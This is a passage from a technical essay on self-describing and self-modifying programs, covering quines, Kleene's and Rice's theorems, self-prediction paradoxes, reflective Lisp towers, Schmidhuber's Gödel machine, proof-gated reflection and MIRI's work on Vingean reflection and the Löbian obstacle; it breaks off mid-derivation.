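In 1899 the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground somewhere in England. Since the map is part of England, it must include a smaller map of itself, which must include a still smaller one, and so on without end. A program that contains its own text seems to face the same problem. If it contains a full copy of its text, plus at least one character that does something with the copy, it is longer than its own text, which is impossible.

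This argument is correct, but a program can produce a full copy of its text without containing one. Here is an example in Python:

```
t = 'print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)'
print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)
```

The first line stores the text of the second line under the name *t*. The second line's first instruction prints "t =" and then the stored text in quotation marks, which `repr` adds, reproducing line 1. Its second instruction prints the stored text without quotation marks, reproducing line 2. The output is therefore identical to the program.

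The program avoids the regress by storing only its second half and computing the first half from it. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine avoids it in a similar way, by both copying its description and building from it.

A program can also use its text instead of printing it:

```
t = 'me = "t = " + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; print(len(me))'
me = "t = " + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; print(len(me))
```

Here `chr(10)` is a line break, and `me` is the program's complete text. The program prints the number of characters in that text, 109. It could also search the text for a particular instruction or pass it to an interpreter.

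Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, extends this to any task a program can carry out. Let *T* be a program with two inputs, a program text *p* and an ordinary input *x*. Then there is a program *R*, with text *r*, such that for every *x*

*R*(*x*) = *T*(*r*, *x*)

A programmer can write *T* as if the program's own text were available as an input, and the theorem guarantees that a version with access to its own text exists.

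The proof needs one tool. If *q* is the text of a program with two inputs, let *s*(*q*, *y*) be the text of the program that runs *q* with its first input fixed at *y*. A computer can write this text mechanically, by adding a line that sets the first input. Now let *D* be the program that takes *q* and *x* and runs *T*(*s*(*q*, *q*), *x*). Let *d* be the text of *D*, and let *r* = *s*(*d*, *d*). Then

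*R*(*x*) = *D*(*d*, *x*) = *T*(*s*(*d*, *d*), *x*) = *T*(*r*, *x*)

The first step holds because *R* is *D* with its first input fixed at *d*, the second because of how *D* works, and the third because *s*(*d*, *d*) is *r*.

The theorem covers every general-purpose programming language, but it provides a program only with its own text, not with a description of the interpreter or hardware. It also does not guarantee that the program will still have its own text after an edit. Suppose someone changes `print(len(me))` to `print(2*len(me))` on line 2 of the example but leaves line 1 alone. The program is now 111 characters long, but *me* is still the 109-character text of the previous version, so the program prints 218 instead of 222. Kleene proved that a correct self-describing version of the edited program exists, but producing it requires the same change on line 1.

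### Working out behaviour from code

Someone can have a program's complete text and still not know what the program will do. For example, a short program can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, with *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. Nobody knew for certain that this program would run forever until Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994.

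Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no program can take the text of any program and always correctly answer whether it has that property. Behaviour here includes whether a program finishes at all.

Kleene's recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose a program *H* could do this. Choose a program *Y* that has the property and a program *N* that lacks it. By the theorem, there is a program *R* that obtains its own text, runs *H* on it, and then behaves like *N* if *H* answers yes and like *Y* if *H* answers no. *R* therefore lacks the property if *H* answers yes and has it if *H* answers no. *H* is wrong about *R* either way, so no such *H* can exist.

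In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) cite Rice's theorem as a reason why giving a system the program for one of its own processes will not, in general, let it determine what that process does. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but particular programs can be easy to analyze. For example, each pass of bubble sort moves the largest remaining number into its final place, so 999 passes must put 1,000 numbers in order. This proves that the routine sorts, and a program could store or find the proof. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checking program that sometimes answers "don't know".

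The theorem does not apply to some questions. One is whether a routine contains a certain instruction, which is a question about code and can be answered by reading it. Another is whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps on a given input, which can be decided by running it for 1,000 steps.

Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A deterministic program with limited memory and no further input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so an observer that watches for long enough could always find out which. This is little help in practice, because one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, and the observer needs memory of its own in addition to the program's.

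### Predictions that defeat themselves

*R* makes *H* wrong by obtaining its verdict and doing the opposite. A system can likewise falsify a prediction of a single act. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor could not fully predict its own future, even if the laws of physics were deterministic. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) divides his case into three arguments. Two are about how much information a predictor can hold about itself and whether it can describe its own describing. The third uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could refuse mathematical questions by printing an error message, and could easily predict that it would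 do so.

They prefer a simpler argument, which Michael Scriven and others developed in the 1960s. A predictor must write down 0 or 1 as its prediction *P* of what another system will do. The other system reads the prediction and then does the opposite. To succeed, the predictor needs *P* to equal the action *A*, but the other system makes *A* = not-*P*. The predictor would therefore have to solve

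*P* = not-*P*

which has no solution. Greater knowledge or computing power doesn't help. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then the action will be 1, and anyone who knows the set-up can work this out, including the predictor. It has the right answer but can't write it down without making it wrong.

Building such a device is easy. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a red light when fed the prediction "green" and a green light when fed "red". Ismael argues that no system inside a deterministic universe could predict everything in it. The laws fix the future only given the total state of the universe, and a system inside the universe can't establish that the facts it has gathered are all the facts there are. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox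 of Predictability*, reply that solving the paradox doesn't require ruling out an all-knowing predictor. They compare the story to someone who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, but adds that hearing this will make you choose something else. That claim is incoherent however much the speaker knows. They seem to be right on this narrow point, since the predictor that writes 0 by default already has the correct answer. But Ismael's argument about the total state doesn't depend on the paradox, so it could still be sound.

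Few self-models describe a system that always does something other than what they predict. Rummens and Cuypers write the general problem as *P* = *f*(*P*), where *f* gives the action that results from prediction *P*. Counting the possible functions suggests that solvable cases are common, although Rummens and Cuypers regard them as exceptional. With two possible actions there are four functions: always do 0, always do 1, do what is predicted, and do the opposite. Only the last has no solution. With *n* possible actions, the share of functions without a solution is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which rises from 25% for two actions towards about 37%. Real systems are not random samples from these functions, but a sorting program's output, for example, normally doesn't depend on any prediction of it, so *f* is constant and a correct prediction exists.

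Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, defends a much stronger conclusion, that no physical agent can predict its own decisions at all. In the argument, Peter's brain works as mechanically as a computer, and he calculates his future decision from a complete description of his brain. Reading the result changes his brain, so the description is out of date. If he recalculates from a new description, the new result changes his brain again. Each step is plausible, but a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he predicts that he will vote for a certain party, and reading this doesn't change his vote, his prediction was correct.

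A program that tries to predict itself by simulation does run into a regress. Takács recounts an argument by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers that the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof about the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever finish). By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, runs it through an interpreter to see what it will output, and then outputs the opposite. When it runs, the simulated copy begins by simulating another copy, which does the same, so the program never outputs anything. Royce's endless series of maps isn't a problem for a program that only needs its own text, but it is for one that has to run that text from start to finish. A program can still use simulation to find out what it would do in a hypothetical situation, as long as the situation doesn't set off the same simulation again. It may also be able to prove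 what it will do without running itself.

### Observing the whole from inside

Thomas Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem concerns the system's state at one moment, so it involves no prediction. It holds in classical and quantum physics, for both deterministic and random processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics*, each set of the observer's possible states after a measurement is compatible with some set of states of the whole system. Under reasonable assumptions about this matching, it cannot distinguish every state of the whole from every other. Mayburov (2004) explains in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* that this is because the observer has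 fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways in which its state can vary) than the system it belongs to.

Suppose a computer has 12 bits of memory, and 8 of them make up a monitor that records the computer's state. The computer has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states and the monitor has only 2⁸ = 256, so each state of the monitor is compatible with an average of 16 states of the computer, which the monitor can't tell apart. An 11-bit monitor would still leave an average of two.

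The counting argument assumes that all 4,096 combinations can occur. If the four bits outside the monitor were always copies of four bits inside it, only 256 states would be possible and the monitor could distinguish them all. Self-printing programs rely on this kind of repetition, since their second line is the same as the text stored in the first. Most 109-character texts lack it and do not describe themselves. Breuer's theorem also covers every passing detail of the present state, whereas a useful self-model may need only the lasting configuration. For example, one bit is enough to record which of two sorting routines the program currently has.

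In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) reaches a related result by a diagonal argument, the same kind used against *H*. In outline, let *o*(*s*, *m*) be the yes-or-no answer that an observer in state *m* gives about a system in state *s*. Now suppose the system is the observer itself, and say that a state *m* has a certain property exactly when *o*(*m*, *m*) is no. If an observer in some state *d* could test for this property perfectly, then for every *m*, *o*(*m*, *d*) would be yes exactly when *o*(*m*, *m*) is no. But when *m* = *d*, this means *o*(*d*, *d*) is yes exactly when it is no, which is a contradiction. So there is at least one yes-or-no fact about itself that the observer can't observe perfectly. This fact is very contrived, however, and the argument does not show that the observer can't observe more useful ones.

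### One part observing another

Self-modifying systems often have one part that edits another, as the updater edits the sorting routine. Fields and colleagues argue that what one part can learn about another is severely limited. They model a system as exchanging a finite number of bits with its surroundings across a boundary. The system contains quantum reference frames, which are physical standards that give measurements meaning, as a metre stick does for length. In their model, these frames are in effect internal processes that read and interpret some of the bits on the boundary.

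According to their Theorem 1, a system cannot use such a process to determine how large the process is, how many bits it reads, or its complete input-output function. It can't determine these things for its other processes either. It also can't determine the size or function of a process in a different system or in another part of the same system.

One step in the proof is hard to accept. Fields and colleagues point out that a process needs more working parts than the number of bits it reads, and infer that it has too few bits to count its own parts. But writing down a number takes far fewer bits than there are things to count, and ten bits are enough for any number up to 1,023. The inference seems to work only if the process has to read every part to count them, but a designer could have stored the total.

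They also derive the result for classical systems on a clearer basis, a theorem that Edward Moore published in 1956. Moore considered a black box, a machine that one can test only by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. No finite series of such tests can identify an arbitrary black box. Suppose a box has one button and has printed 0 for each of the first 1,000 presses. It may always print 0, or it may switch to 1 on the next press.

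However, finite tests can be enough if the tester knows something about how the box is built. A deterministic box with at most 500 internal states must return to an earlier state within 500 presses, and from then on it repeats itself. So if it has printed 0 for the first 500 presses, it will always print 0. Moore's theorem covers a tester who knows no such limit, which is not the situation of a program that can read its own code.

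According to Corollary 2, the result most relevant to self-modification, one part of a system cannot detect context shifts that replace one process in another part with a different process. Fields and colleagues then explain this in weaker terms, saying that the first part can notice from statistics of the second part's behaviour that something about the context matters, but can't determine what the different contexts are. They apply similar reasoning to self-editing software and conclude that the editing module can't fully determine how an edit affects another module's behaviour, either before or after making it.

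The weaker version is much more plausible, because detecting a change is easier than identifying the process that changed. After the faulty edit to bubble sort, one incorrectly sorted list is enough for the updater to conclude that the new routine is not equivalent to the old one, even without a theory of how the new routine works. Correct outputs on a thousand lists would not prove that the two are equivalent, since they might differ on the next. Black-box tests can therefore refute a self-model even when they can't fully confirm it, so Fields and colleagues go too far when they rule out empirical testing of self-models in general.

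Fields and colleagues go further still and conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory". To confabulate is to invent an explanation and sincerely believe it. They cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people asked to explain their own behaviour tended to draw on commonly held theories about its causes instead of the actual causes. This is evidence about human explanations. Their conclusion doesn't follow from Theorem 1, which leaves open how accurate an incomplete self-model can be. The sorting program's text file omits nearly everything about the computer the program runs on, yet its answers to all ten test questions were originally correct, so a self-description can be incomplete without being made up.

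Elsewhere in the paper, Fields and colleagues make the milder claim that a system can have a model of itself, but only one made of rules of thumb that it learns with help from its environment. A text file written by a programmer would loosely fit that description. To tell whether a particular self-description is confabulated, one has to investigate how the system produces it and whether it would have been different if the facts had been.

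### Limits that a rewrite makes worse

All of these limits apply to a system that never modifies itself, and some are no worse for one that does. Breuer's limit depends on how much of the system lies outside the observer. Replacing one routine with another of the same size doesn't affect it. But an agent that keeps adding memory and tools without enlarging its monitor will have more and more states that the monitor can't tell apart. The paradox of prediction gets worse only if the rewrite makes the system more inclined to defy predictions, and a rewrite could also remove that inclination.

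Moore's limit gets worse when a system rewrites itself, because test results apply to the version that was tested. If the box with at most 500 states rewrites itself after the 500th press, the proof that it will always print 0 no longer holds. The rewrite may also have added states, so another 500 presses might not be enough. A system that changes faster than it can finish its tests will never have a full set of results for its current version, unless it can show that some old results still apply.

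Rice's theorem rules out a general method for determining what programs do, but a program that stays the same needs only a proof about itself. The proof that bubble sort works is a few lines long, but it does not cover merge sort. If the updater might install any routine at all, and must always determine correctly whether the routine sorts, it needs the kind of general method that Rice proved impossible. It can instead install only routines for which it finds a proof, but it will then reject some that would have worked. Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty if the successor will itself rely on proofs to decide what to do.

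## Can a system be built whose self-description changes with it?

The Python program's description of itself stays accurate only if whoever edits the program makes the same change in two places. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith worked on a way to avoid this in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), which introduced 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp. A 3-Lisp program can examine and change the process that is running it, an ability known as computational reflection.

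### Causal connection

In *Computational reflection*, Maes defines a reflective system as one that reasons about itself "in a causally connected way". Maes's example is a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If something pushes the arm, the stored position changes to match, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves there.

In a reflective system, the description is of the system itself. Maes concludes from this that the system always has an accurate representation of aspects of itself, and that its status and behaviour always comply with that representation. The system can therefore change itself by changing its description.

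Both guarantees follow from the definition, so they don't show that anyone can build such a system. The robot arm needs a sensor and a motor. If the sensor breaks, the stored position can become wrong, and the program is no longer causally connected to the arm. A builder still has to find a link that doesn't break.

Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, compares the two-way link between a system and its self-description to a magic kingdom where a cake automatically yields its recipe and vice versa. He adds that self-reference in mathematics involves no causation, because mathematical systems don't run. Kleene's recursion theorem, for example, provides no way to update a program's stored text after an edit.

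### A description that the interpreter runs

The simplest way to keep a description and a system in agreement is to have only one of them. Here is a small calculator in Python:

```
rules = {"/": "a // b"}

def run(op, a, b):
    return eval(rules[op])

print(rules["/"], run("/", 7, 2))
rules["/"] = "a / b"
print(rules["/"], run("/", 7, 2))
```

The table `rules` contains the text of the calculator's division rule. The function `run` looks up that text, and `eval` carries it out. In Python, `//` divides and drops the fraction, while `/` keeps it. The program first prints `a // b 3`, then rewrites its own rule and prints `a / b 3.5`.

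The calculator's description of how it divides changed in the same step as its behaviour, because `run` executes that description and there was no second copy to go out of date. Maes calls this procedural reflection and remarks that it leaves no real problem of causal connection to solve.

3-Lisp applies the idea to the interpreter's state while a program is running. The program can access two parts of that state. The environment lists the variables and their values, and the continuation represents the rest of the calculation. In one of Maes's examples, a program divides *x*, which is 36, by *y*. A reflective function first looks for *y* in the environment. If *y* is 12, the function returns 12 and the answer is 3. If *y* has no value, the function gives it the value 1, and the answer is 36 instead of an error message.

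Environments and continuations are mostly temporary working state, so changing them is often not self-modification in the strict sense. According to Asai (2011), 3-Lisp's successors Brown and Blond gave programs access to the state of the computation, and Asai's language, Black, added the ability to change the interpreter. Amin and Rompf (2018) later built Purple, in which every aspect of the language's semantics can change while a program runs.

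### The tower of interpreters

The calculator can change its division rule, but `run` is not in the table. To include it, the programmer would have to describe `run` and add something to carry out that description, which would then need its own description.

Lisp programmers had already written Lisp interpreters in Lisp, but Smith points out that these are only models of the interpreter that is actually running and have no causal connection to it. A model can't look up a value that the real interpreter has given a variable, and it keeps running when the modelled program executes a command to quit.

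Smith solved this by accepting the series of interpreters and connecting them. In 3-Lisp, an interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program at level 0. The level 1 interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, run by an identical interpreter at level 2, and so on without end. When the user's program calls a reflective procedure, the level 1 interpreter runs that procedure as part of its own code. The procedure receives the level 0 program's environment and continuation, and can change what happens next at level 0. It also has its own environment at level 1, so its variables don't clash with those of the program it is examining.

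Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, show how this looks to a Brown user. A session starts with a prompt from level 0. Typing `(exit 'foo)` ends the level 0 interpreter and passes the word *foo* to level 1, which prints it and shows its own prompt. Another `exit` leads to level 2, and the user can keep exiting without ever reaching a last interpreter.

An ordinary computer can run this infinite tower because nearly all the levels are still in their starting state, so an implementation need not create a level until a program reaches it. Wand and Friedman represent everything above the current level by a metacontinuation, in effect a list of the continuations waiting at higher levels. Moving up a level removes one from the list, and moving down adds one. Smith mentions a complete implementation of 3-Lisp in about 50 lines of 2-Lisp, its non-reflective predecessor.

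This shortcut weakens the claim that the description is the thing that runs. The program that actually runs is the 50-line implementation, which is not one of the interpreters in the tower. Maes acknowledges that such languages need a second interpreter, written in another language, and that someone has to guarantee that it behaves like the one in the description. In 1984 Smith had not yet proved this for 3-Lisp. If the two interpreters differed, a 3-Lisp program could have an inaccurate description of its own interpreter, just as the robot program could have an inaccurate position for the arm.

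### Aspects of a system and the fixed kernel

Maes guarantees accuracy only about "aspects" of a system, and gives two reasons for this restriction in a footnote. Representations never contain complete information about what they represent, and a system can't modify itself without limit and still run. Maes says there must be "a kernel of the system which cannot be made explicit and modifiable", but doesn't prove this and only refers to the problem of bootstrapping, which is how to start a system that needs itself in order to run.

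In the calculator, this fixed kernel consists of `run` and the Python interpreter. If someone edits `run` to swap *a* and *b* before applying the rule, the calculator gives about 0.29 for 7/2, but its table still contains `a / b`. Moving `run` into the table would let the calculator describe and change it, but other code would then have to read the table and execute `run`, and that code would be the new kernel.

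The designer of a reflective language can decide how much to leave out of its self-description. Smith calls a feature "absorbed" when the description explains it by using the same feature, as when an interpreter handles "and" in a program by using "and" in its own code. 3-Lisp makes environments and continuations explicit but absorbs the memory that contains the program's data structures. It also completely absorbs the active process that drives the computation, because Smith had no theory of what a process is.

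The terms of the description also limit which questions a system can use it to answer. Maes compares three descriptions of a Lisp interpreter. The shortest is a single line, so a program can refer to its interpreter only as a whole. A longer one has a separate line for each kind of expression, so a program could use it to change where functions look up their variables, but it leaves out the continuation, which the shortest one includes. The third describes the interpreter in terms of machine registers, which is useful for questions about time and memory but hides the interpreter's recursive structure. All three can be accurate and causally connected, yet they would score very differently on the same list of questions.

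### Accuracy about code and accuracy about behaviour

Suppose the sorting program had no text file and answered questions about itself from the routine that the interpreter runs. After the faulty edit, it would correctly report that the comparison sign is <. It could also find the output for 5, 1, 4, 2, 8 by running the routine. After the switch to merge sort, it would have an accurate copy of the new routine, but Rice's theorem would still limit what it could determine from that copy. A causal connection keeps a self-model accurate about the code, but the system must still work out everything that depends on the code.

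Maes's second guarantee, that behaviour always complies with the self-representation, is therefore weaker than it sounds. In procedural reflection the representation is the program itself, so even a faulty program meets the guarantee when it runs.

Maes also describes an alternative called declarative reflection, in which the self-representation consists of statements about the system, such as that its reasoning must stay within a time limit. Compliance with these statements would be much more valuable, but the interpreter would have to find a way to make them true. Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could build such a system. A statement such as "this routine will always finish" would face the same obstacle from Rice's theorem.

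Reflection can even make a program's behaviour harder to work out. Maes warns that the text of a reflective program is no longer a reliable guide to what the program does, since the program may have installed a different program or interpreter while running. In 1998 the computer scientist Mitchell Wand proved a more precise result for languages in which a procedure can receive the text of an expression instead of its value. Normally, a programmer can replace *x* + *x* with 2*x* anywhere in an ordinary arithmetic program without changing the result. But a procedure that receives the text can return 1 for the first expression and 0 for the second. In Wand's setting, two expressions are safely interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their local variables. This restriction removes one of the main methods for proving that a rewrite preserves behaviour.

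### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a different approach, a theoretical design for a computer that rewrites its own program whenever it can prove that doing so is useful. The Gödel machine's self-description is a set of axioms about its program, which are separate from the instructions they describe.

At each time step, the machine's whole memory is a string of bits, *s*. Fixed hardware determines how *s* changes from one step to the next. Part of *s* is the program *p*. The initial program, *p*(1), contains a proof searcher and a possibly quite poor routine for dealing with the environment. The machine also has a utility function *u*, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

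The axioms are part of *p*(1). Hardware axioms describe how every instruction changes the memory. Initial state axioms describe the memory at time 1, including the program, for example by specifying that bits 7 to 9 were 010. *p*(1) can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a program can print itself. Other axioms cover rewards and costs, the environment, arithmetic, probability and the utility function.

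The proof searcher tests proof techniques, which are short programs that generate proofs. It gives each technique an amount of time that depends on a probability assigned in advance. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in the third phase, two in the fourth and four in the fifth, starting again from the beginning each time. A technique can add an axiom to its proof or apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, and the available instructions don't allow invalid steps. A technique can also propose new code, called *switchprog*.

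Another instruction, *state2theorem*, turns the present contents of memory into a theorem. Suppose a technique calls it on bits 6 to 9 at time 7,770,000, and reading them as 1001 takes 5,555 steps. The instruction then adds the theorem that these bits were 1001 at time 7,775,555. The technique doesn't have to derive this from the machine's initial state, because the computation has already shown it to be true. *state2theorem* adds nothing for parts of memory that change while it reads them, such as the pointer to the current instruction, although the machine may be able to deduce their values by analyzing its code.

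The search is for a target theorem of the form

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)]

*Env* is the state of the environment, and ⊕ means that the memory is as it would be at time *t*₁, except that one bit, *switchbit*, has the value shown. The machine runs *switchprog* if that bit is 1 and continues with *p* if it is 0. The theorem therefore means that switching at time *t*₁ has higher utility than not switching. Proving this doesn't require calculating either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the short time the change takes.

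A machine that continues with *p* also continues to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that a switch is optimal relative to the utility function and the axioms, not merely better than the present program.

When a technique reaches a target theorem, the instruction *check* tests whether there is time to act before *t*₁. If there is, it sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed and transfers control to *switchprog*. The new code can then rewrite all of *p*.

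### What a Gödel machine keeps after a rewrite

The initial state axioms don't become false when the program changes, because they have dates. The statement that bits 7 to 9 were 010 at time 1 stays true whatever those bits are now. Theorems from *state2theorem* also have dates, so they stay true too. A date would have kept the self-describing Python program's stored text true as well.

However, the machine can't determine its current code from a true statement about its first version alone. It has to work forward from time 1 using the hardware axioms and its past inputs, or read its memory with *state2theorem*. Reading its memory is a form of rebuilding, and it has to be repeated because the searcher erases the current proof, including any theorems obtained this way, before testing each new technique.

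The hardware axioms have no dates, but they remain true as long as the hardware stays the same. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine with a 100-year life might spend 10 years building faster hardware. If it then moved its program to the new computer, the old axioms would no longer describe the computer it was running on.

No part of the design restores the axioms or the proof searcher if a rewrite removes them. Schmidhuber allows the machine to replace its axioms with theorems derived from them to save time. If the original axioms were true, the new ones will be true too, but they may contain less information. For example, the machine could keep a theorem about how fast a routine is and drop the axioms that specify the routine's code. It could also change its utility function if it first proved that the change was worthwhile under the old one.

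The machine may even delete its proof searcher. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as quickly as possible. Searching for proofs would then waste time, so the machine might delete most of its software, including the searcher. Its successor would be unable to prove anything about itself and need not have any self-description. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases a machine would only speed up parts of its searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs. That is reasonable in a complicated environment, where further improvements are valuable, but it depends on what is useful to the machine, and the design does not require it.

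The Gödel machine therefore keeps an accurate self-model only when its old axioms imply that keeping one is useful. The calculator's division rule, by contrast, stays readable whether or not anyone benefits from that, because `run` needs the rule to divide.

Schmidhuber contrasts the Gödel machine with earlier designs whose proof searchers were permanent, and writes that it has "no unmodifiable software at all". This does not refute Maes's footnote, because the machine still has a fixed kernel in its hardware. New code can't alter the parts of memory that the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock, or the rule by which the hardware executes instructions.

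### Modifications that carry proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes returning to reflective towers but requiring a proof for every modification. Amin argues that reflection became hard to reason about because checking changes was impractical. In Amin's view, this has changed because proof checkers now work on large pieces of software and language models can propose changes together with proofs about them.

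The proposal has three components. The substrate is the system that changes, such as an interpreter. The proposer, which can be a person, a language model or a search program, suggests a modification and supplies evidence for it. The gate is a small mechanical checker that examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the modification, so nobody has to trust the proposer.

Amin's main example is a tower modelled on Black. Each level's environment contains the rule that the level below uses to apply a function to its arguments. A program can replace this rule. Normally `(+ 1 2)` gives 3, while `(2 3 4)` is an error because 2 is not a function. The proposed rule treats a number in first position as an instruction to multiply, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24.

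The gate requires a proof that the new rule is a conservative extension of the old one, meaning that whenever the old rule returns a result, the new rule returns the same result. The multiplication rule passes because it changes only calls with a number in first position, which used to fail. Amin's second example is a rule that doubles every numerical result. If a program installs it on top of the multiplication rule without the gate, `(2 3 4)` gives 48 and `(+ 1 2)` gives 6. The gate rejects this rule because no proof of conservative extension can exist.

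Amin published one version of the code in *lean-emerald*, under the user name namin. It is about 3,600 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The main theorem covers programs that don't modify the tower. If such a program returns a value in the original tower, it returns the same value after any series of modifications that the gate accepts. Another theorem shows that if two such programs return the same value under one gate, they do so under every gate. For example, the program 0 and a program that applies the identity function to 0 return the same value under every gate. This doesn't contradict Wand's result, which concerns expressions inside programs that can inspect their text.

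The main theorem implies that some descriptions of the system's behaviour stay true without anyone updating them. Suppose the tower's self-model has the entries "`(+ 1 2)` returns 3" and "`(2 3 4)` returns an error". The first stays true after every accepted modification, but the second becomes false when a modification adds the multiplication rule. Entries about errors, the interpreter's code or its speed may become false because the theorem covers only the values that programs return.

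However, the gate also refuses many useful changes. With such a gate, the calculator could not have changed its division rule, because 7/2 already returned 3 and the new rule returns 3.5. This policy prevents the correction of any wrong answer. Other policies could allow corrections, but they would guarantee less about old descriptions. In *lean-emerald*, moreover, the gate accepts only modifications from a list whose proofs Lean has already checked. The system selects from changes that someone prepared beforehand, which is much easier than evaluating whatever a proposer might invent.

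The gate's policy can change only if the gate one level up approves. The program that checks the proofs stays fixed. This is the clearest difference from the Gödel machine, which may replace or delete its checker. Because the tower's checker is fixed, there is never a question of whether to trust a successor's new way of checking proofs.

Allowing policies to change creates a further problem. In an earlier version, namin's *lean-grey*, a program can replace a level's policy with another from a fixed table. Amin proves that every old result survives if all the policies in the tower and the table are sound, meaning that they accept only conservative extensions, whatever the current rule is. This assumption is necessary because, under a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a rule that makes basic operations return 0. Someone outside the tower therefore has to establish that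 the policies are sound. Amin suggests that no program inside the tower could verify this for itself, but has not proved it, because the formalization doesn't yet define what a program can verify.

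## Can an agent know in advance what its rewritten self will do?

An agent that is about to rewrite itself often has a copy of the new code, so it could try to work out what its successor will choose in each situation. This fails if the successor is supposed to be more capable. If a chess program could calculate a stronger successor's move in any position within the time allowed, it could play those moves itself and would already be as strong as the successor. *New report*, a 2015 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this limit the Vingean principle, or Vinge's principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

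The principle still allows some prediction. The chess program can predict a forced move, and given enough time, it can run the successor's code on one position to see which move it picks. The sorting program's updater could do the same by passing merge sort and a list to an interpreter. But the interpreter would then do all of merge sort's work, so the updater would learn the output only by sorting the list. The updater can learn that the output will be in ascending order with much less computation, because a short proof about merging covers every list.

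### Aims and methods instead of moves

Vingean reflection is reasoning about a system, often a later version of oneself, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. This gave them good reason to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning and that it would play well.

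An agent needs this kind of reasoning even if it never edits its code. Yudkowsky's other example is a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know in advance what they will think, but the extra minute is worthwhile only if their thinking will be aimed at winning.

According to MIRI, the usual model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected utility, does not reflect the principle. The textbook method for evaluating an action that leads to further choices works backwards from the last one, so the agent must know every later choice before making the first. MIRI's researchers therefore studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered formal proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

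### Statements about whatever the successor does

A proof can use a quantifier, an expression such as "for every" or "there is", to cover choices that nobody has listed. Yudkowsky's rule is that an agent should talk about its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The agent could then say "For every position, whatever move the successor makes, it will first have proved the move safe", but not "In this position, the successor will move its queen".

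Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent built to make such statements easy to prove. For each observation, a fallback policy supplies a default action, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester can propose a different action, but it must attach a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default.

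Suppose this agent considers a successor with the same design but a much cleverer suggester. The agent doesn't need to understand the new suggester, which could be an enormous neural network. By reading the verifier's code, the agent can prove that for every observation, the successor will take either the default action or one that comes with a valid proof. This would stay true however often the suggester changed. To approve the successor, the agent then only has to conclude that an action with a valid proof is as good as it was proved to be.

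### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that an agent can't take this last step if it uses the same theory as its successor. A theory here is a set of axioms and rules of inference, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Call the theory *T*, and write *T* ⊢ *A* for "*T* proves *A*". Statements about proofs can also appear inside *T*, where □*A* means that *T* proves *A*. Let *S*(*a*) mean that action *a* is safe, and leave out the default actions, which the agent can check separately. The agent would like to argue as follows:

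(1) *T* ⊢ for every *a*, if the successor does *a*, then □*S*(*a*)

(2) *T* ⊢ for every *a*, □*S*(*a*) → *S*(*a*)

(3) *T* ⊢ for every *a*, if the successor does *a*, then *S*(*a*)

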